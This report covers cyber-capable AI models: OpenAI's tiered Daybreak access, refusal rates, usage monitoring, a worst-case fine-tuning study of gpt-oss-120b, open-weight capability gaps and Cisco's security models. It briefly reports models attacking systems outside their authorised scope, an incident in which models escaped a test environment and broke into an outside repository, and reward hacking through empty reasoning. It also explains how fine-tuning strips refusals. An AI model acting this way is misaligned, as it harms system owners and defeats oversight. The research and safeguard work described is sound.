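| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Analyses compiled programs without their source code | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Refuses less | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 22 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | Also more skilled | Trusted defenders |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Refuses much less | Customers in the Daybreak Red tier |
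| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | More skilled, and strays less from its assigned targets | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

OpenAI's two announcements of GPT-5.5-Cyber don't give a risk rating. Its developer page *Cybersecurity checks* classifies GPT-5.6-Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI is therefore supplying outside customers with a model that is at the top level of its risk scale and is trained to refuse less than the model it came from.

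The purpose of the training has also changed. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said the company had trained the May preview mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. The June version was also more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 81.8% and 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

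Scores from different announcements aren't comparable, though, because OpenAI moved to a new implementation of ExploitGym in August. The 32.1% it reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber in November is lower than the June score, but GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on the new implementation.

The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, isn't always better than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at all tasks, but the results in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) are more mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at ExploitGym and at finding unknown flaws and judging how serious they were. Sol did better on a harder exploit test and on a test that combined finding flaws with writing them up. OpenAI attributes the second of these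 results to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. A team that mostly finds and reports flaws might do better with Sol, as long as Sol doesn't refuse.

### Removing the classifiers and retraining the model

By August OpenAI had made the vetting programme part of Daybreak, its range of security products, and divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gave approved users the security variants. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from frontier models.

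OpenAI measured the effect of each tier with an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login. The table shows the share of requests each model completed.

| Model and access | Completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

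Removing the external safeguards made almost no difference on these requests because Sol's own training still made it refuse, so OpenAI had to change the weights. But when Anthropic lifted its classifiers for Red Team users, Opus 5.5's completion rate rose from 0% to 68% with no retraining. The two companies used different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI relies more on trained refusals for this kind of work and Anthropic more on classifiers, which would explain why only OpenAI needs separate variants.

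OpenAI picked the test's requests from the most sensitive end of security work. The test didn't cover code review, malware analysis or incident response, which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how useful Blue is for that work.

### One penetration test at three levels of access

A penetration tester attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Suppose a retailer hires one to test its web shop and signs a letter that names the server. The shop uses a web framework with a published flaw, and the tester wants to know whether an attacker could exploit it there.

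OpenAI's May announcement sets out three levels of access to GPT-5.5 and shows how the model responds to two requests that fit this case. The first is for a program that demonstrates a published flaw, and the second is to run that program against a live server. For each request, the announcement compares responses at only two of the three levels.

| Access | Intended for | Demonstrating the flaw | Testing a live server |
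|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | General work and programming | Refuses and suggests safer checks | No sample |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Most defensive work, including malware analysis and checking patches | Writes the program and a vulnerable test server to try it on | Refuses and suggests checks that don't exploit the flaw |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks, penetration testing and controlled validation | No sample | Prepares the attack and tries it on the local test server |

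With default access, the tester either gets a warning that the system has flagged the conversation or is offered a substitute, such as a script that checks the framework's version, which doesn't show whether an attack would succeed. With Trusted Access, the tester can do all the preparation in a lab but has to carry out the last step without the model. GPT-5.5-Cyber helps with that step too. OpenAI's sample doesn't show a real attack, since the only break-in described in the model's output is on the test server.

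The retailer's letter does not affect either answer. Neither sample request mentions permission, and the answers differ because the accounts have different levels of access. An approved tester could send the same request but name a stranger's server. OpenAI's terms prohibit this and make users responsible for staying within the permission they have.

OpenAI has begun to look for ways of checking, and in June it said it would work with business customers to give its safeguards information about the systems they operate or protect. If OpenAI knew which servers belonged to the retailer, it would have one of the facts a classifier can't get from the text of a request. OpenAI has also added checks to GPT-6 Cyber on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

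The letter covers one server, and a model that moves on to another machine in search of a way in could make even an honest tester responsible for an illegal break-in. OpenAI reports that, in a test with a tempting service outside the permitted scope, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited the service in 5.51% of runs without special safety instructions, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on reporting by CyberScoop, says the training included a simulation modelled on a summer incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into an outside code repository. OpenAI's fine-tuning therefore makes the model more likely to attack permitted targets and less likely to attack others.

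### Who gets in

OpenAI's help page for Daybreak describes the current admission process. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. For a company, anyone on staff can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Governments have a separate form. OpenAI may ask applicants about:

- the organisation and its security capabilities
- the defensive work they want to do
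- the account or workspace they plan to use
- anything else it needs to verify who they are and whether to trust them

OpenAI says it then weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't say how much each factor counts, what evidence is enough, or how long a decision takes. A contract doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic's guide is more specific; it names certificates and gives target times for decisions.

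Daybreak Red requires a separate approval, and only businesses and other organisations can apply, though some individuals have it as an exception. This looks stricter than in August, when OpenAI described Blue and Red together as available to approved individuals and organisations. GPT-6 Cyber requires a third approval on top of Red, and OpenAI verifies the customer's security setup.

The check on individuals can be light. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, interviewed Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics startup, who looks for software flaws as a hobby. Justicz said he got into Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had found a flaw years earlier and asked it to find others at least as serious. Two hours later it had found one that could have let attackers take over servers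 running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it.

His case supports the programme, since a hobbyist with no security employer got access and made many servers safer. It also shows the programme's weakness. Checking a driving licence, like OpenAI's identity checks for reinforcement fine-tuning, doesn't reveal what someone intends to do.

The same approval now buys less than it did. The help page lists which models refuse less in each tier.

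| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Refuses less | Refuses less |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Refuses less |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Refuses less |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Refuses less |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Refuses less, with separate approval |

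Customers who already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber can still use it, but OpenAI will remove the preview version from its API on 1 February 2027.

For the newest general models, a freelance tester with Blue therefore gets the same safeguards as someone who never applied. Justicz complained that OpenAI had "nerfed" Blue, making it less useful for finding flaws. The table doesn't confirm this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model he used, but it is consistent with his complaint for the newer models. The tester hired by the retailer could use GPT-5.6-Cyber if they worked for an approved firm. Otherwise, the most they could get is GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals.

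### The conditions attached

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's programming tool Codex the user then turns it on for a request. Some safeguards and refusals remain even in Red. To make accounts harder to steal, OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small physical devices used to log in, for individual accounts since 1 September. By default, customers can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from network addresses they have registered.

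Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's requests and the answers to them. Customers who want it must negotiate it separately, and to use GPT-6 Cyber with it, they must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing. A testing firm that has promised its clients confidentiality may therefore need two approvals before it can start.

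In late October OpenAI emailed individual users to say it would start training on their Daybreak Blue sessions on 29 November, even if they had switched training off, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026). Business customers were exempt. OpenAI wanted the data to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse, and records of real defensive work could well help it recognise such work.

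But those sessions can contain unpatched flaws or a client's code. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an immediate backlash and a second email that promised an opt-out. The Vanguard USA, again citing CyberScoop, reported in November that customers could keep opting out. The first email also announced that individuals would lose API access to Blue from 20 November, but could keep using it in Codex or move to a business account.

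Access on other platforms is narrower. For Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red, but not GPT-6 Cyber.

Ordinary Daybreak customers can't build the models into products for their own clients or resell access. They may test a client's systems with explicit permission, but the client can't use the model. Security firms that want to offer more can apply to a partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners may use both tiers in products, managed services and work for clients, as long as access to the models stays with the partner. The named partners include Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Cisco and CrowdStrike, along with specialist firms such as SpecterOps. Firms apply through a form, and OpenAI contacts them if it thinks their work is a good fit.

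The company with the 400 malware reports could apply for Blue to analyse malware internally. It would have to become a partner to sell a malware assistant to its clients, and Anthropic currently doesn't offer that route for such products.

### Monitoring after admission

Admission doesn't end the checks. For models rated High or Critical, OpenAI's automated systems look for suspicious security activity in a customer's API traffic, and *Cybersecurity checks* describes what happens next:

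1. If the activity passes a certain threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model. Further requests return an error.
2. The withdrawal can affect the whole organisation. If the organisation labels each user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by a person.
3. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI can also block individual requests, sometimes halfway through an answer.
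4. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can ask support to restore access before the suspension ends after seven days.

OpenAI expects this to affect only a small share of traffic, but admits that it may flag legitimate work while it adjusts the systems. Penetration testers are especially likely to be flagged, since a good test looks like an attack. If a testing firm with 30 staff hasn't given each of them a separate identifier, one flagged test could stop all 30 from working for up to a week, perhaps in the middle of a job with a fixed end date. Separate identifiers would limit the damage to one person, so firms have a strong reason to use them.

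OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber more extensively, including checks for emerging threats and stolen credentials, and blocks some high-risk help outright. OpenAI and the security company Dragos tested the protections on a mock power plant, using requests that progressed from exploring the network to taking unauthorised control of devices. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI refined the safeguards afterwards.

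OpenAI leaves part of the oversight to customers. If they let a model act through tools, OpenAI tells them to check each action against the approved scope before it runs, ask a person about unclear or risky actions, keep logs, and stop the model whenever the review system isn't working. A small firm would have to set up this review process, though a large one may already have staff for it.

### No route to further fine-tuning

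OpenAI has not published a way for approved users to fine-tune its security variants. The Daybreak help page explains how to choose models, switch on access and fix errors, but doesn't mention fine-tuning. The self-serve fine-tuning service, which OpenAI is closing, has never included a GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. Partners can build and test products with OpenAI's engineers, which could in principle involve training a model for them, but OpenAI doesn't describe any such training. Customers can adapt the instructions, the tools and the rules for reviewing a model's actions, but not the model's weights.

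OpenAI doesn't give a reason, though its own results suggest a good one. It has trained GPT-6 Cyber to help with attacks and to keep to permitted targets. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples undid most of a small model's refusals. If GPT-6 Cyber's restraint were as fragile, a customer could damage it by accident, for instance by fine-tuning it on successful attacks in which nobody stopped at the edge of the permitted scope. OpenAI would have to repeat its scope test on every tuned copy. Nobody has published an experiment on whether this kind of restraint survives fine-tuning.

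As with Mythos and 3.8 Flash Cyber, even a firm that has passed every check has no published way to train the model on its own reports.

### The case for wide access, and who gets left out

OpenAI says it wants to make cyber defence democratic. "Frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few," it wrote in June. But under any vetting programme, the company that runs it decides who gets the best defensive tools.

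In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting the model is practical, because it can write exploits as well as patches, and that vetted defenders gain a head start. He objects that vetting suits companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, but not the open-source projects those companies depend on. When similar models become widely available, the maintainers of those projects will face the attacks without having had the head start.

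OpenAI's criteria partly support this objection. Its action plan from April describes tiers based on trust, need and defensive impact, which run from people securing their own code to organisations that can protect others at scale. A sensible argument for this is that if Cisco finds and blocks an attack, a great many customers benefit, so each approval provides a lot of protection relative to its risk.

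By the same measure, though, open-source maintainers should be among the first to get access. A flaw in one networking library can affect thousands of systems. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Many of those developers have no organisation that could apply for Red on their behalf.

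OpenAI has mostly responded by helping the maintainers. Its Patch the Planet initiative, founded with the security company Trail of Bits, pays researchers to help open-source projects find and fix flaws. The researchers ask the maintainers about their priorities, then check each finding and patch before passing it on. More than 30 projects had signed up by June, including cURL, Go and Python, and the first five-day sprint produced dozens of accepted patches. Participating projects also get credits and conditional access to OpenAI's code-scanning tool. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources.

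This helps, and an overworked maintainer may find a checked patch more useful than access to GPT-6 Cyber. It doesn't fully answer O'Shei, because OpenAI and its partners still choose which projects benefit. Subsidies also don't help people who aren't eligible to apply, and money can be a barrier even for those who are. Justicz told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several flaws.

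OpenAI has also argued that wide access makes everyone safer. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but the company still reserved the most sensitive capabilities for trusted defenders. The argument gets weaker as models get better at exploiting the flaws they find. In OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same system. This improvement could be why OpenAI has kept its strongest models out of Blue, though it hasn't said so.

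Some security professionals draw the opposite conclusion. They told TechCrunch, where Fernholz's article first appeared, that limits on frontier models put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. They have a point about everyday defensive work, where a refusal delays a defender but barely slows an attacker who has another model. Their argument is less convincing for GPT-6 Cyber, unless the open-weight alternatives are about as capable.

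OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over restricted access, most visibly in their rules. When OpenAI wrote that sentence in June, Anthropic was giving its Mythos model to organisations that secure critical software, so the sentence reads as a criticism of Anthropic's approach, though the post doesn't name the company. Their positions have since partly reversed. Anthropic now accepts individuals for Mythos with some of the security blocks lifted, while individuals who use OpenAI's newest models get standard safeguards. Anthropic still blocks most attack work for individuals, so neither company gives a freelance penetration tester the same access as an approved firm.

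Figures on who applies and who gets in would make the dispute easier to settle. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. In April its target was thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, so it may have reached at least the target for individuals. OpenAI doesn't break the number down by Blue and Red or by firm size. It also hasn't published how many applicants it turns down, how many approved users it has suspended for misuse, or how many of those suspensions it reversed on appeal.

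## OpenAI's test of how much fine-tuning adds to hacking ability

OpenAI can vet and suspend users of GPT-6 Cyber, but not users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released on 5 August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model to hack barely improved its hacking ability.

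Until then, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Qi and colleagues had already shown that a little training could remove refusals, so those figures were a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the means to collect suitable data, and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. The original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then took the attacker's role, using its own training software for reasoning models, which is probably better than what most real attackers have.

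OpenAI removed the model's refusals with further training. The resulting version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on a general science test. OpenAI also trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. It reported separate scores for the released model, the version without refusals and the specialised versions, so readers can see how much of a change in score came from removing refusals and how much from added ability.

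### Capture-the-flag exercises and simulated networks

The security training was meant to make the model as good as possible at carrying out attacks on its own. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations, which requires more than a programming assistant.

OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, which security specialists commonly use for practice and competition. A contestant gets a deliberately flawed program or an encrypted message and has to break it to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, which makes the exercises convenient for reinforcement fine-tuning. The set included high-school and university exercises, as well as some with no assigned level. The model had a command line with security tools and could browse the web, but OpenAI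 blocked sites that contained solutions.

OpenAI kept a set of professional-level exercises for the final test, and counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. It also used five simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, where the model had to plan an attack and combine several steps. In one, the model had to move between the machines of a mock online shop. OpenAI rated four of the networks easy and one medium, and all five were simpler than a real company's network. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but expected a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the exercises.

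The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be well below its High level for cybersecurity.

### Almost no improvement

On the professional exercises, the security-trained model scored slightly higher than the released model, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% without help, before and after training. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but OpenAI says in the model card that no model solved any network even with hints. They tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

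OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions, and a setup in which the model chose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how many attempts that would take, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way. With an invented p of 5%, a model would need about 27 independent attempts to reach 75%, but about 730 if α were 0.5. For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker who is searching downloaded source code for flaws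 might be able to afford that. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small improvement. The released model never refused in the security tests, so removing its refusals couldn't raise its scores. Browsing didn't help much either, since the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something that helped it in only 4%.

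Most of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood time limits, mishandled its tools, gave up too early and guessed, and abandoned promising approaches. On the simulated networks, it made poor use of the hints. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work with tools over many steps, so it isn't surprising that 264 more exercises didn't fix these problems.

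### Lost refusals in biology

In biology, removing the model's refusals made a large difference on one test, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a third-party summary of the study, gives the scores after each step. The table compares them with scores on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where refusals weren't a problem.

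| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Long answers on biological threats | Mistakes in laboratory procedures |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.0 | 26.5 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 22.5 |
| Web browsing added | 66.9 | 25.6 |
| Biology training added | 71.5 | 28.2 |

On the first test, removing the refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points, because the model already had the knowledge. On the second test, all the steps together added less than two points. The summary isn't wholly reliable, since it lists o3 as ahead on a third test where Wallace and colleagues report their own model one point ahead. But they too attribute most of the biology improvement to browsing and the loss of refusals.

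OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's ability in biology during its original training, by filtering hazardous material out of the data and roughly halving several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much data from those datasets.

### What a restriction on customer fine-tuning mainly prevents

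These results suggest that a restriction on customer fine-tuning mainly protects the model's refusals. An attacker with a large budget and OpenAI's own software gained little hacking ability, so an ordinary customer would probably gain less. But removing refusals is cheap and can give the customer access to a lot of ability the model already has.

For cybersecurity, though, the study directly supports only half of this conclusion, that training added little ability. It couldn't measure the effect of losing refusals, because the model treated capture-the-flag exercises as harmless and never refused them. The evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals of malware requests comes from the earlier experiments, which used other models.

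If lost refusals are the main danger, a provider should put most of its effort into testing what a tuned model will agree to do and into monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's refusals. A full test of hacking ability after every customer job would cost a lot and rarely find anything.

A developer that designs a whole product around security can apparently achieve more than this experiment did. OpenAI says the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was more capable than GPT-5.5 as well as more permissive. A customer with unusual data might also achieve more. The 264 exercises included plenty of cryptography but no real zero-day flaws, and a security company with years of private exploit research would have the material that OpenAI lacked.

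### The release decision and its reviewers

OpenAI considered whether the fine-tuned model reached the High level, and whether the release would give attackers much that they couldn't already get from other open-weight models. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the experiment and concluded that the fine-tuned model wasn't High in either field. The cybersecurity conclusion relied heavily on the comparison with o3.

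OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. On most tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 scored about as well. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned these models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller than it looked. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because if every new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release looks acceptable but the series can still reach High or Critical capability.

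OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. Because the fine-tuning took so many resources, OpenAI says, it didn't ask them to repeat the work.

METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR's review didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight.

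METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the model came to High. The missing criteria matter less for cybersecurity, because a model that can't complete an easy simulated network without help is unlikely to be near High.

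A more relevant objection for cybersecurity is that the tests needed better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan, remember and divide up its work. One reviewer recommended this for all the tests, according to OpenAI's published list of recommendations. OpenAI had tried some and expected little benefit from more. But the model typically failed because it managed its time poorly or gave up too soon, and good scaffolding might help with those problems more than security training did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was simple and could have led them to underestimate the model's ability.

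### Whether the result holds for newer models

The experiment covers one developer's model from mid-2025. Models have since become far better at the things gpt-oss did badly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attributes recent gains in hacking ability to broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming, according to a report on GPT-5.5's security tests by the news site The Decoder.

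This agrees with OpenAI's finding that general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, but it makes the finding harder to apply to current models. Once a model can manage its time and tools, missing security knowledge may become the main obstacle, and specialised training could then add more than it did in 2025. Alternatively, general training may now teach so much about security that specialised training would add even less. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on a recent model to find out.

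Some recent open-weight models have few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits or conduct attacks. An attacker wouldn't need to fine-tune Kimi K3 to get this help.

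### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Making a weak model strong at hacking through fine-tuning seems difficult, so the choice of starting model matters a lot. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on security work. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A month before the July estimate, AISI official Andrew Strait had put the gap at 5 to 7 months (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

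AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically skilled beginner to expert with over ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks. The best documented of these tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. To find the gap, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well as each one.

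| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gap | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the 32-step network | As far as Opus 4.5 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Gap | Just under 7 months | Apparently more than 7 months |

The last entry is an inference. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't among the best closed models for security, so V4-Pro's gap on this network must be longer than the headline range. Open-weight models therefore seem further behind closed models on long attacks than on single tasks, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

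AISI didn't optimise the open-weight models for its tests and says it probably underestimated them slightly. OpenAI's experiment suggests that training on a few hundred extra exercises wouldn't have closed much of the gap, at least for a model like gpt-oss.

### How long a restriction can withhold an ability

Someone who can't remove a closed model's refusals can use the best open-weight model instead. Restricting the closed model therefore withholds only its extra ability, and only until an open-weight model catches up.

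In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the 4-to-7-month gap applied to them, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. With the same gap, the abilities of GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, would be available without restrictions between March and June 2027.

These dates are rough illustrations. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on attack tasks, so open-weight models may take longer to match them on the hardest work. But a developer could shorten the wait by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

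OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers train o4-mini, a model released in April 2025. About four months later, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which came close to o4-mini on general tests. A customer whose training file OpenAI had rejected could then train a similar model on their own machines without any screening. OpenAI's checks on o4-mini still protected its service from abuse, but they could no longer keep that level of ability away from a determined attacker.

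Restrictions are more useful on the newest model. Each ability reaches open-weight models after some months, but by then the provider may have a better model to restrict. As long as this lag persists, attackers who depend on open-weight models stay several months behind defenders who have access to the best closed ones. AISI calls this a preparation time, in which defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. The lag doesn't help an organisation that can't get access to those models, or one that takes a year to install a patch.

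## Cisco's open security model, and what restrictions cost defenders

A security team that doesn't want to send its data to a closed provider, or wait for approval, can train an open-weight model itself. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, did this on a large scale. Its Foundation AI team, set up in March 2025 (Cisco, 2026), trained one of Meta's Llama models on security text and published the weights.

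### Five billion tokens of security text

Cisco released the first model, Foundation-Sec-8B, in April 2025. The team started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model that Meta had trained to predict the next word in text but not to follow instructions. Cisco then trained it the same way on security documents. Cisco calls this "continued pre-training" and reserves "fine-tuning" for later training on examples, but both change the weights of an existing model.

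Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, describe how they prepared the data:

1. A crawler started from security websites and followed links only from pages that seemed relevant. Other programs collected material from sources that the team already knew to be good.
2. The team converted the files to plain text and removed documents that weren't about security. A list of 800 keywords let through too many irrelevant pages, so the team trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that a Gemini model had labelled.
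3. The team removed duplicate paragraphs and personal information, and repeated good descriptions of attackers' methods so that the model would see them more often.

This reduced 4 TiB of raw data to 25 GiB, or about 5.1 billion tokens. Cisco built its own collection partly because filters designed for ordinary web pages discard useful security material. One common English-language filter would have removed entries from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, because they contain so much code and so many abbreviations.

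Cisco's presentation says the collection also includes red-team playbooks, guides to carrying out authorised attacks. A closed provider's data screening might well have rejected these playbooks.

### Training the model to answer and to reason

The base model could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes the chat version that Cisco released in August 2025. The team used supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. They avoided teaching it new security facts at this stage, because earlier research suggested that doing so makes models more likely to invent things.

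A third version, released in January 2026, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, went back to the base model and trained it on about two million examples that they had generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model. Just over a quarter of the examples were about security, and about a third were maths and programming. (They put the base model's security text at 8 billion tokens, not 5.1 billion, and don't explain the difference.)

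Reinforcement fine-tuning came next. The model wrote five answers to each question, and a program scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method compares each answer's score with the average for its group, and training makes the better answers more likely. If two of the five are right, the average is 0.4, so the right answers score 0.6 above it and the wrong ones 0.4 below.

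At first, the model learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the program checked only the answer. Yang and colleagues fixed this by penalizing reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive.

### Results against general models

Yang and colleagues compared the reasoning model with 18 others on ten security tests. The table gives six of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Llama" is Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B.

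| Test | Llama | Foundation-Sec reasoning model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of weakness behind a known flaw | 53.1 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| The same task with recent flaws | 47.3 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Questions on threat intelligence | 60.7 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| Finding attack techniques in a description | 13.2 | 49.1 | 57.8 |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 33.5 | 41.1 | 64.3 |
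| General security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9 | 72.5 | 88.8 |

To name the type of weakness, a model matches a CVE entry to a type in CWE, a public catalogue of weaknesses. Cisco's small model beat every other model in the comparison on this task, but its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 2.5 points to 0.3 on recent flaws, and a 0.3-point lead is within the margin of error. Cisco's training data included CVE entries, so the model may have already seen some of the older answers. But its lead over Llama was about the same on old and new flaws, so the training taught it more than a list of answers.

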